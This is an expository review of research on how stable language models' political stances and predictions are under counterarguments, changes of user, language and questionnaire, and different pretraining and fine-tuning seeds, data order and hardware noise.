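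The twelve models had between 1.5 and 70 billion weights and are small or old by current standards. Eight leaned left overall and four leaned right. The team had made three of those four lean right by training them with DPO on about 2,000 examples. Among the left-leaning models, 37.5% of stances were stable and left-wing, 10.5% were stable and right-wing, and the other 52% reversed under argument. Among the right-leaning models, 42% reversed.

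In response to a statement about taking from each according to ability, an OLMo model and a Mistral model both gave left-wing answers, and a Gemma model gave a right-wing one. When given a counterargument, OLMo defended its answer and Gemma kept its own, but Mistral changed its answer to agree with the counterargument. Asking each model only once would have classified OLMo and Mistral as holding the same position.

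When a model reversed its position under one argument, it was usually wavering rather than firmly defending both sides. Kabir and colleagues repeated the test with three independent sets of arguments, and most models almost never held a stable left-wing stance under one set and a stable right-wing stance on the same topic under another.

Unstable stances were also the easiest to change through training. After the DPO training toward right-wing answers, unstable left-wing stances became stable right-wing ones about 58% of the time, while stable left-wing stances rarely did. Kabir and colleagues did not vary the seed, but if deliberate training changes unstable stances most easily, accidental differences between training runs may do the same.

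Asking a model the same question repeatedly can give some warning that its position is unstable. The team drew 20 answers per statement and measured how much their meanings varied. When they paired an unstable topic with a stable one, the unstable topic had the more varied answers 54% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. So a model can give much the same answer 20 times and still abandon it when someone argues.

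One-sided arguments can also move a model away from the position they support. *MillStone* (2025) reports that arguments against a TikTok ban moved Llama 3.1 8B 12.2% toward favoring the ban. Every model that went through the paper's full test also had issues on which one-sided arguments had no effect. When a model reverses its answer, the argument may therefore have persuaded it, or the extra text may only have disturbed it. Counting reversals does not distinguish between these two cases.

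### Changing the user

A stable position should also stay the same when the audience changes. In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this for facts rather than opinions. They asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, and repeated each request 100 times, each time with a description of a different fictional user. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

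Average similarity ranged from 0.79 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.91 for Grok-3, with a mean of 0.87. By topic, it ranged from 0.79 for the job market to 0.90 for G7 leaders. One small Gemma model described older workers' labor force participation to one user as rising steadily, and to another as having fallen sharply during the pandemic before recovering.

These figures don't show how much the user's identity mattered, because Banyas and colleagues used the models' default sampling settings and report no baseline in which the same user asks twice. Two requests from one person might also produce different facts, especially on a topic as broad as the job market. There are only seven G7 leaders to list, so answers on that topic would be similar whoever asked. To isolate the effect of the user, a study would have to subtract the variation between answers to the same user.

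### Changing the language and the questionnaire

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did include a baseline of this kind. They gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. All five stayed on the economic left in every language. But of the ten possible pairs of models, four or five ranked in the opposite order in Spanish or French from English, depending on the language and the axis.

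GPT-3.5 shifted the most, scoring −5.65 on the economic axis in English and −0.87 in French (lower scores are further left). Across repeated runs, the size of a shift between languages had a standard deviation of at most 1.09 points, so a shift of 4.8 points is far too big to be sampling noise. Some of the reversed rankings are much less convincing. GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.06 points apart on the English social axis, so their order could easily change in another run.

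The team then changed the questionnaire. The broad pattern held under new machine translations, with 12 of the 13 most robust shifts remaining. Rewording had larger effects. GPT-3.5's economic score was 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English, but this difference vanished when the team paraphrased both versions. In English alone, paraphrasing moved four models' economic scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points. The original English scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were within 0.07 points of each other, so the wording of the test mattered far more than the choice among these three models. On a different political questionnaire, scores still varied by language, but often for different models or in different directions.

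Levy Yeyati and colleagues also describe a contrary result from Weeber and colleagues (2026), who used statements from voting-advice websites and found very few significant differences between models' answers in five Western European languages. This may be partly because they kept only the six of fifteen models that passed their robustness checks. Models that give steady answers in one language may also give the same answers across languages.

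Barmettler compared how language models answer a questionnaire with how they vote on concrete decisions. Sixty-six models answered Smartvote, a questionnaire Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. Nine leading models also voted on 48 real Swiss referenda after reading the government's official summaries, but Barmettler left one out of the main analysis because it refused so often. The remaining eight agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referenda.

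One possible explanation is that left-wing parties more often campaign for change, and that models become cautious when a proposal has specific costs. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals. It rejected 91% of those where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where yes was the conservative vote, so its votes look more like a general tendency to reject proposals than a political position. The two tests also use different answer scales and cover different subjects, so the exact size of the swing is uncertain. Even so, a score on a general questionnaire is weak evidence of how a model will judge a particular bill.

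Language affected the votes of some models much more than others. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, and Mistral Large on only 50%. Mistral Large voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, though it also refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Testing in one of these languages therefore gives a fair idea of the results in the others for GPT-5.4, but not for Mistral Large.

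### When a difference between two models counts

These results suggest that researchers should count a difference between two models' answers as a difference in stance only if it keeps the same direction when they reword, reorder and negate the question, and is clearly larger than the differences they get by repeating the same test on one model. The same rule applies to two copies of a model that differ only in their training seed.

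Both models need to answer the same versions of the question, because a shared reaction to the wording then cancels out. Here are three imaginary models, with the share of their answers that support immigration in each of four versions:

| Version of the question | Model A | Model B | A minus B | Model C | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 60% | +12 | 50% | +22 |
| Paraphrased | 58% | 45% | +13 | 66% | −8 |
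| Options reversed | 66% | 55% | +11 | 44% | +22 |
| Negated | 60% | 48% | +12 | 48% | +12 |
| Average | 64% | 52% | +12 | 52% | +12 |

Models B and C have the same average support, 12 points below model A's. Model B is less supportive than A in every version of the question, so the two differ in stance as long as 12 points is well above the variation between repeated tests. Model C is more supportive than A when the researcher paraphrases the question, so its average mostly reflects which versions the researcher happened to choose.

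Two models can differ steadily without taking opposite sides. Model A leans toward immigration in all four versions, but model B crosses the 50% line. To show that two models take opposite sides, a study has to find each of them on its own side in every version. It also needs several sampled answers per version, or another way to measure the probabilities, because greedy decoding hides how close a model is to an even split. The study should count refusals separately, because a difference in refusal rates is a real difference in behavior but can distort the balance among the remaining answers.

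A difference that appears only in German, or only on one questionnaire, can be real, but the claim should be limited to that language or questionnaire. When the list of questions is long, some differences will also appear by chance. If a statistical test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, comparing two identical models on 1,000 questions will find about 50 differences. Running the same comparison between a model and itself shows how many differences to expect from noise alone.

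## Pretraining the same model again with new random seeds

Early evidence about pretraining seeds came from BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT fills in missing words instead of writing the next one, so it cannot chat, and researchers fine-tune a separate copy for each task. In their 2020 work on underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the large version of BERT five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each model 20 times per task, again with new seeds, for a total of 100 models per task.

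In one task, the model had to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All the models got between 96.0% and 96.5% of the ordinary test cases right. The team then measured how far each model relied on gender stereotypes, for example by linking "she" more readily than "he" to a nurse. They computed the correlation, across many occupations, between the model's leanings and the share of women in each occupation in the United States. A correlation of 0 means the leanings are unrelated to who does the job, and 1 means they follow it perfectly. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

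Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so part of the difference arose during pretraining. Every correlation was positive, so the seed changed how strongly a model followed the stereotype but never reversed it.

### Twenty-five copies of BERT

Five pretraining runs give only a rough idea of the spread. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained a smaller version of BERT 25 times on the same books and Wikipedia articles, with new starting weights and a new data order each time. They trained five small classifiers on top of each copy to resolve pronouns and tested them on 720 sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy hardly varied, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation with real job statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

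The classifiers also had random seeds, which could have caused the spread. To check, the team averaged the five scores for each copy of BERT. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, but it would have been 0.05 if the choice of copy made no difference. The team also trained 25 classifiers on each of a few copies. Those built on the copy with seed 0 averaged 0.37, and those built on the copy with seed 1 averaged 0.57.

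Sellam and colleagues also trained each copy a little longer on text in which a program had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, a drop about one and a half times the standard deviation between seeds, so the change of data moved the typical model further than a typical change of seed did. Even so, some copies without the extra training were less stereotyped than the average copy with it.

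Sellam and colleagues also measured how often two models gave the same answer. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, models with different pretraining seeds agreed on 90.1% of ordinary test cases, and models that shared a pretraining run but not a fine-tuning seed agreed on 93.6%. The gap was wider on cases designed to catch models that only look for shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". On these cases, agreement was 81.9% across pretraining seeds and 88.3% within a single pretraining run, and accuracy varied by almost 20 points with the pretraining seed.

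Fine-tuning on many examples made the copies agree closely on questions like those examples, but less closely on unfamiliar ones. Much of the remaining disagreement came from the fine-tuning seed, since even models fine-tuned from the same copy disagreed on 11.7% of the trick cases.

### Ten seeds at five sizes

The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, are closer than BERT to the models behind today's chatbots because they predict the next token. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new pretraining runs to the existing run at each of five Pythia sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights). All 50 models trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a public collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens. The seeds changed both the starting weights and the data order. Because the software shuffles documents before cutting them into fixed-length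 chunks, the chunks also differed between runs.

At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at 410 million weights. In those two, the prediction error suddenly jumped during training and the final scores were worse. A developer who saw such a jump would probably restart the run, so these two runs are weak evidence about the models that companies release.

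Similar accuracy does not mean similar answers, so van der Wal and colleagues also measured inter-seed agreement, the rate at which a model gives the same answers as the one trained with seed 0. Two models that guess at random will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means that the models always agree, and a κ of 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. Suppose each question has four options and both models choose each option equally often. They would then agree 25% of the time by chance. A κ of 0.5 is halfway between that and full agreement, so the models give the same answer 62.5% of the time and different answers 37.5% of the time.

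On two sets of science questions, κ peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were only beginning to do better than guessing. The team suspects that all the models were still choosing the same wrong default answer at that point. By step 10,000, κ had fallen to about 0.5, and it stayed there until the end of training.

Over the same period, each model's answers moved steadily closer to its own final answers. Agreement between the runs did not rise, as it should have if training had been pulling every run toward the same answers. Different seeds settled on partly different answers, so a model whose answers have stopped changing during training may still hold a position that another seed would not have produced.

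The PolyPythias models were also tested for gender bias, for example by measuring how often they rate a stereotyped sentence as more likely than its opposite. The scores varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues warn that this probably reflects small or badly written tests more than real differences in bias. The same concern applies to the BERT results, which cover only 60 occupations. Sellam and colleagues partly addressed it by repeatedly resampling both the trained models and the test items, which accounts for the small number of items but not for badly written ones. The copy with seed 1 remained more stereotyped than the copy with seed 0 in about 99% of the resamples.

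### From answers to probabilities

Cohen's κ looks only at the answer each model ranks first, so it can miss or exaggerate differences between the models' probabilities. Fehlauer and colleagues avoided this by comparing the full probabilities of PolyPythias models with the KL divergence, which also measures how far fine-tuning moves a model from its base. They computed it for pairs of models that differed only in seed and averaged it over 4,662 positions in text that the models had not trained on. Here is how the two kinds of measure treat some imaginary pairs of models, using natural logarithms:

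| Model 1 says "yes" | Model 2 says "yes" | Same first choice? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | No | 0.001 |
| 60% | 40% | No | 0.08 |
| 60% | 90% | Yes | 0.31 |
| 90% | 10% | No | 1.76 |

The third pair always agrees on its first choice but is further apart than the second pair, which always disagrees.

Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases in training:

- Until about step 16, every model spreads its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, so the models are alike because none has learned anything.
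- From step 16 to step 256, the models learn how common each word is but ignore the context. Word frequencies are the same for every seed, and the models quickly become more similar.
- From step 256 to step 2,000, they start to use context. Each model does so in its own way, and they move sharply apart.
- After step 2,000, the models slowly grow more alike again, and larger models do so faster. The smallest ones finish about as far apart as they were before training.

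The models' predictions improved throughout, including in the third phase, so models can all get better at predicting text while becoming less like each other. The last phase begins at about the time induction heads form. These are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help stabilize training, but their only evidence is that the two events coincide.

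Agreement also varied widely from word to word. Models with different seeds came to agree well where the next word was common or was a function word such as "the" or "of", and less well where it was a noun, verb or adjective. Where the next word was rare, their predictions ended up further apart than before training.

The likely reason is the number of examples. A common word appears in so many sentences that every run learns nearly the same probabilities for it, whatever the order of the sentences. A rare word appears in too few, so each model has to extrapolate from what it has learned about similar words and contexts, which can differ from seed to seed.

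### Why larger models agree more

Fehlauer and colleagues point out that if models matched the true probabilities of the text perfectly, they would all be identical, because there is only one set of true probabilities. Larger models can match these probabilities more closely, while smaller ones can only approximate them more roughly, in ways that may differ between seeds. This would explain why only the larger models kept growing more alike, although the paper did not test the explanation directly.

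The comparison used five of the ten seeds at each size. At 410 million weights, the five included one of the two runs that had gone wrong, which would tend to make the largest models look less alike than they normally are. That run therefore probably doesn't explain the trend toward agreement among larger models. The trend also appeared in a test of which of two sentences is grammatical. But even the largest models had only 410 million weights, far fewer than a current chatbot.

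A simpler explanation for why better models agree more on tests with right answers is that they make fewer errors, which leaves less room for disagreement. Two models that are each right 60% of the time can agree on as few as 20% of the questions, but if each is right 95% of the time, they must agree on at least 90%. So agreement on science questions should rise as models improve, even if the seed matters just as much for questions without a right answer.

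### Repeated runs with billions of weights

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights each, using the design of Meta's Llama 2. Only the starting weights differed, because the team kept the data order fixed. Each model trained on 210 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the OLMo 2 corpus. The typical spread between seeds was small on most tests:

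| Test | Number of questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 points |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.41 points |
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 points |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 points |

The spread was largest on COPA, which has only 100 questions, so a change in two answers moves the score by two points.

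These total scores do not show how often two of the models gave the same answer. If a new seed turned 1,000 correct HellaSwag answers into wrong ones and 1,000 wrong answers into correct ones, the score would not change. The small spreads at 7 billion weights are therefore compatible with the κ of 0.5 that van der Wal and colleagues found in much smaller models, where accuracy was also stable.

Madaan and colleagues also found that the spread between seeds depends on question format. They gave the ten models MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. When the models had to pick a letter from A to D, they averaged 25.9%, barely better than guessing, with a standard deviation of 0.57 points between seeds. When the team instead compared the probabilities of the full text of each option, the average rose to 37.5% and the standard deviation fell to 0.22. The models could identify some correct answers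 by their text but had not yet learned to express them as letters. An opinion questionnaire with lettered options could likewise measure each base model's tendency to favor certain letters instead of its stance.

More recently, in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights three times on 21 billion tokens, varying the starting weights and the data order together. Its average scores over ten tests were 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%. Models of the same design trained on other mixtures of web text, code and mathematics averaged between 42.8% and 52.2%. Changing the data moved the average by as much as 11.5 points, compared with half a point for changing the seed.

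*ReScraper* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 400 million weights, trained with five seeds on each of two web corpora. The worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other. The average scores for the two corpora differed less, in relative terms, than those for the mixtures at 3 billion weights, but the gap was still more than three times the standard deviation between seeds.

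Some narrower skills varied more. In the three runs by Yamaguchi and colleagues, scores for the correct use of quantifiers ranged from 72.4% to 79.3%, and scores for words such as "ever", which normally need a negative or a question, ranged from 58.5% to 66.5%. Both skills depend more on meaning and usage than on sentence structure. Scores for matching words such as "this" and "these" to the right nouns stayed between 95.3% and 96.2%. However, the quantifier and "ever" scores also swung by several points between checkpoints of a single run, so the differences between the three seeds may partly reflect when training stopped.

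Three runs are also too few to catch an uncommon outcome. If one seed in ten led to the opposite stance on immigration, three runs would miss it 73% of the time, ten runs 35%, and 25 runs, as in the MultiBERTs, about 7%.

### From science questions to immigration

Most of these tests have right answers, and researchers have compared only small models answer by answer. The implications for a model's stance on immigration therefore depend on why the models agreed or disagreed.

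When models agree because they have learned the right answer, that agreement does not extend to questions about immigration, which have no right answer in the same sense. If they agree because they have learned the same word frequencies, the agreement may extend to text like that in the corpus, but less so to a user's request for a verdict.

The findings on rare words suggest that seeds may matter less for a famous dispute than for an obscure one. Pretraining data contains a great deal about immigration, but perhaps only a few pages about whether a country should choose members of its upper house by lottery. This is an extrapolation, because Fehlauer and colleagues measured the frequency of single words rather than issues, and a common word can appear in an unusual argument.

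It is also hard to generalize from the disagreement on the science questions. A small model that has not learned an answer may give two options almost equal probabilities, so a new seed can easily change which one comes first. A larger model would have learned the answer, and the disagreement would disappear. On a value question, learning more might leave the two sides just as close in probability.

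The gender results come closest to measuring a stance in these experiments, because they concern a leaning that good test scores do not determine. The corpus seems to have set the direction of that leaning, and the seed its strength. If stances on immigration work the same way, the seed will regularly decide which side a model takes only if the typical model is close to an even split. Suppose that support for immigration varies between seeds in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the average model gives supportive answers 70% of the time, only about 2% of seeds will produce a model that mostly opposes immigration. If the average is 52%, with the same spread, about 42% of seeds will.

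These results also cover only base models, or base models with a narrow classifier on top, not assistants. Post-training could erase or enlarge a difference between models pretrained with different seeds. Developers often build the reward model on a pretrained model too, so the pretraining seed may also affect an assistant through the reward scores used to train it.

Researchers could run a direct test without new pretraining runs. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses three families of models that differ only in their seed: Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi. DataDecide includes separate families for two training corpora, so researchers could compare the effect of the seed with that of the data. Since base models do not reliably answer questions, researchers could measure the probabilities each model assigns to opposing statements about immigration, in several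 wordings, and check whether the side with the higher probability changes with the seed.

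## Separating data order, starting weights and hardware noise

In most of these pretraining experiments, a new seed changed both the starting weights and the data order, so the results can't show which one changed a model's answers. To separate their effects, researchers use two seeds, one for the weights and one for the data order, and change only one at a time.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated the effects of starting weights and data order when fine-tuning the large version of BERT on four language tasks. Every run began from the same pretrained weights, so the weight seed set only a new final layer, which held 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights. On each of the three smaller tasks, the team trained every combination of 25 weight seeds and 25 data orders, for 625 runs per task.

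On one task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, scores across all 625 runs had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. The standard deviation averaged 5.8 points when only the data order changed and 5.9 when only the starting weights changed. If the seeds for order and weights had each independently contributed half the variance (the square of the standard deviation), fixing one of them would have cut the standard deviation to about 4.3 points. These figures imply that roughly four-fifths of the variance came from particular pairings of weights and order, or from noise that neither seed controlled.

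Part of the spread comes from failed runs, which did little better than always giving the most common answer. A few seeds were still better than others on average. Weight seed 12, an arbitrary number, came first on two of the four tasks, second on one and third on the other.

### Why the effects do not add up

*Pre-training under infinite compute* reports a similar test for pretraining. The team trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of web text, with five runs per condition. They measured the loss, or average prediction error, which is about 3.6 for a model of this kind.

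| What changed between the five runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

The variances of independent effects add up, so changing both should have given a standard deviation of

√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105

The measured value of 0.0082 is closer to the value for either change alone, which suggests that one change is enough to alter the course of training and a second adds little.

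However, five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the losses follow a bell curve, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value, so the true standard deviation, measured at 0.0082, could be between 0.005 and 0.024. That range includes 0.0105, so the test does not rule out independent effects. It also cannot show whether starting weights or data order matter more.

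Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, provide much firmer evidence, with 100 runs per condition, though on small models. They varied one source of randomness at a time and fixed the others. Hardware noise has no seed to fix. It comes from cuDNN, a software library that runs neural networks on graphics chips and works faster when its results can vary slightly from run to run. In one test, a single operation varied by 0.003%. Summers and Dinneen switched this noise off while they tested the other sources, although doing so reduces speed by about 15%.

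They trained a network to sort pictures into ten classes, which it did with about 90% accuracy, and a small language model to predict the next word. For each condition, they measured how often two runs gave different answers:

| What changed between runs | Disagreement, image model | Disagreement, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| Data order | 10.6% | not tested |
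| Hardware noise | 10.5% | not tested |
| The last binary digit of one weight | 10.6% | 17.7% |
| All the tested sources of randomness together | 10.7% | 17.4% |

Replacing every starting weight had no more effect than letting the chip round its sums differently.

### Runs that diverge with every seed fixed

For the one-digit test, Summers and Dinneen changed one randomly chosen weight by the smallest amount the computer can store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else identical. In one pair of image models, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. The pair's final accuracies were similar, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but models that differ in this way still disagree on about a tenth of the test pictures.

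This explains why the effects do not add up. Even a tiny difference between two runs grows until they are about as far apart as two unrelated runs, so another source of randomness can't push them much further. But in the simplest networks, which have no layers between input and output, changing one digit left every test prediction the same.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when training is sensitive to small changes. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and finished training both with the same data order and no other noise. They then blended the weights of the two networks in different proportions. If a blend predicts worse than the networks it combines, the two networks have reached different solutions.

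In small image networks, changing one weight at the start of training reliably led two otherwise identical copies to different solutions. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. After the halfway point, the copies reached different solutions only if the change was very large, about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights.

Summers and Dinneen seem to have found the opposite. When they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and then introduced randomness, the final accuracy varied nearly as much as it did without the shared start. But Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network only once, while Summers and Dinneen let in new noise at every later step. Ordinary training is more like Summers and Dinneen's experiment, because each new batch of shuffled data disturbs the network again, so two runs that share their first weeks of training can still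 produce different models.

Pretrained models are far more stable than new ones, but longer pretraining does not always make them more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the copies with the most pretraining were the most likely to split into different solutions. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo on mathematics problems.

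A developer can therefore reproduce a model exactly by fixing every seed and switching off hardware noise, but the model's answers are just as arbitrary. If the seed determined the model's stance on immigration, changing the last digit of one weight might have led to a different stance. We don't know how often that would happen, because these experiments measured predictions of picture labels and next words, not opinions.

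Some behavior survives all of these changes. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested models on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models more often predict "John", the repeated name, because the parts of the network that copy a repeated name develop before the parts that suppress it. The paper checked nine training runs of a model with 160 million weights from the PolyPythias collection, which changed the whole seed, the data order or the starting weights. In every run, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, to 27.7% on average at the lowest point. The dip therefore probably comes from something all the runs shared, such as the corpus or the network's design. The average does not show whether data order or starting weights had more effect on the dip's depth.

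Even deliberately changing the order of the training data can leave the broad course of training unchanged. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared Pythia models trained on text in random order with models trained on text sorted by three measures of linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same sequence of phases, and differences in training stability were smaller among larger models.

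### When the order carries information

A random shuffle spreads documents for and against immigration throughout training. A developer who trains on one source and then another can change the order much more, because most of the documents on one side may come last.

Imagine a model with a single weight, which is the percentage of its answers that support immigration. It starts at 50%. Each supportive document moves it 2% of the remaining distance toward 100%, and each opposing document moves it 2% of the remaining distance toward 0%. The developer has 100 documents of each kind:

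| Order of the documents | Final support |
|---|---|
| Alternating, with an opposing document last | 49.5% |
| Alternating, with a supportive document last | 50.5% |
| All supportive documents, then all opposing ones | 12% |
| All opposing documents, then all supportive ones | 88% |

Random shuffles would give results around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. The example overstates the risk for real models, partly because developers usually shrink the updates toward the end of training, which reduces the influence of the last documents.

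Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, gives the general formula for two sources, A and B, and one small update on each. Let θ₀ be the starting weights and η the size of the step. The gradients g_A and g_B are the directions in which the loss on each source rises fastest, so training moves the opposite way. H_A and H_B describe how those gradients change as the weights move. After the update on A, the gradient for B has changed by about −η × H_B g_A, so the model ends at

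θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

Training on B first gives the same expression with A and B swapped in the last term. Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

At this level of approximation, the order matters only to the extent that an update on one source changes the gradient for the other. The difference is proportional to the square of the learning rate, η², so it is tiny for a single pair of small steps. With AdamW, an optimizer that keeps a running record of past gradients, the difference is proportional to η instead.

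Sweeney tested the formula on four language models with pairs of sources such as news and legal text. Given two models trained on the same pair in opposite orders, the formula correctly identified which was which in 92% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The trace of training order faded with further training.

Data order can also affect how well a model learns. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models that trained on code, mathematics or other languages before English predicted English less well than models that started with English. This held for models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights.

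### A trace of when the model learned something

In *Fresh in Memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger found that a model's internal activity shows roughly when it learned about something. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights in six stages, each with questions and answers about a different group of famous people. They replaced the names with random strings so the model could not use what it had already learned about these people.

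The team then asked the finished model about each person and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. When they averaged the activations for each stage and projected them onto a plane, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training. A simple classifier could distinguish people in the first stage from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people left out of the classifier's training. When the team repeated an earlier stage at the end of training, that stage's average moved to the most recent end of the line.

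The trace was also still detectable after 30 more passes through all six groups shuffled together. The classifier was right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence did not fully explain the classifier's accuracy.

After extra training, the model could identify the stage in which it had learned about a person with about 80% accuracy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that models use this information in normal operation. If a model did, it could favor either the newer or the older of two conflicting claims, but the experiment did not include conflicting claims.

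### Teaching opposite claims in opposite orders

A direct test of data order would train one copy of a model on arguments for immigration and then arguments against it, a second copy in the reverse order, and a third on both sets shuffled together. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave training on contradictory statements in different stages to future work. The closest experiments each lack part of this design.

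*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trained a model on pairs of biographies that differed in only one detail, such as the university a person attended. Both versions were in the same training mix, so the experiment can show how a model stores a contradiction but not whether it favors the version it saw later.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on one fact, then on ten others, and then asked about the first. The model answered correctly less than 10% of the time when the later facts were presented as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% of the time when they were presented as varied examples. How the first fact was taught made little difference. Nothing indicates that the later facts contradicted the first, so this is a test of forgetting, but it suggests that the style of later text could affect whether a model keeps an earlier stance.

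A model may not forget new claims especially fast when they conflict with what it already knows. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) found that the inserted facts that lasted longest were neither fully consistent with the model's knowledge nor random. For a value question, though, the corpus already contains both sides, so neither argument would be new in the way those facts were.

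### The last text before post-training

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) reversed the order of two bodies of text, but they measured refusals of harmful requests rather than opinions. They started from an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, trained on about 49 billion tokens, and made six branches that differed only in their next 500 million tokens. Every branch then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

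After supervised fine-tuning, the branch whose earlier training ended with ordinary web text and the one whose training ended with safety text refused about equally often. The safety text consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. DPO, which rewarded general helpfulness, then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch but only 24.0 in the safety branch.

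To isolate the order, the team trained two more branches on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. The figures are the percentage points of refusal that each branch lost during DPO:

| Set of harmful requests | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest | 34.8 | 50.7 |

Both branches trained on the same material, so the difference comes from its position in training. The content also mattered, since a branch that finished on mathematics got no protection and one that finished on text about norms and values showed no consistent effect.

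The effect shrank as pretraining grew longer. With the same final stage of 500 million tokens, the advantage of safety text over web text was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, about 3 points after 504 billion and 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The 3-point advantage is smaller than its standard deviation between seeds, which was 4.5 points. A developer who adds a short final stage to a fully pretrained model should therefore expect little of this effect, although final stages are often much longer than 500 million tokens.

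Fine-tuning taught these models to refuse harmful requests, and the safety branch also refused more harmless ones. A stance on immigration may depend less on the last few documents than refusal does, since arguments about immigration appear throughout the corpus. But Lu and colleagues show that two branches can behave alike after supervised fine-tuning and then diverge under the same DPO. Researchers would therefore have to test a model again after the last stage of training to find out whether the order of the pretraining text affects its stance.

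## Fine-tuning the same model again with new random seeds

Fine-tuning takes much less computation to repeat than pretraining, because every run can start from the same pretrained weights. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test cases.

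The team then tested the models on the trick cases that Sellam and colleagues later used on the MultiBERTs. On cases that swap two people, like the one about the judge thanking the lawyer, the worst model got 0% right and the best got 66%. The average was 19%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Every model did badly on some other trick cases. For example, "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor", but no model got more than 4% of such cases right. A researcher who tested only these sentences would have seen all 100 models make the same mistake and found them almost identical.

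Even on ordinary cases, the models agreed less than their scores suggest. On average, any two gave the same answer 93.1% of the time, but on 28% of the 9,815 cases, some of the 100 models were right and others wrong. The models split exactly in half on eight cases. In one, they had to decide whether "152 judges and lawyers showed up" follows from a report that more than 100 judges, lawyers and dignitaries were present.

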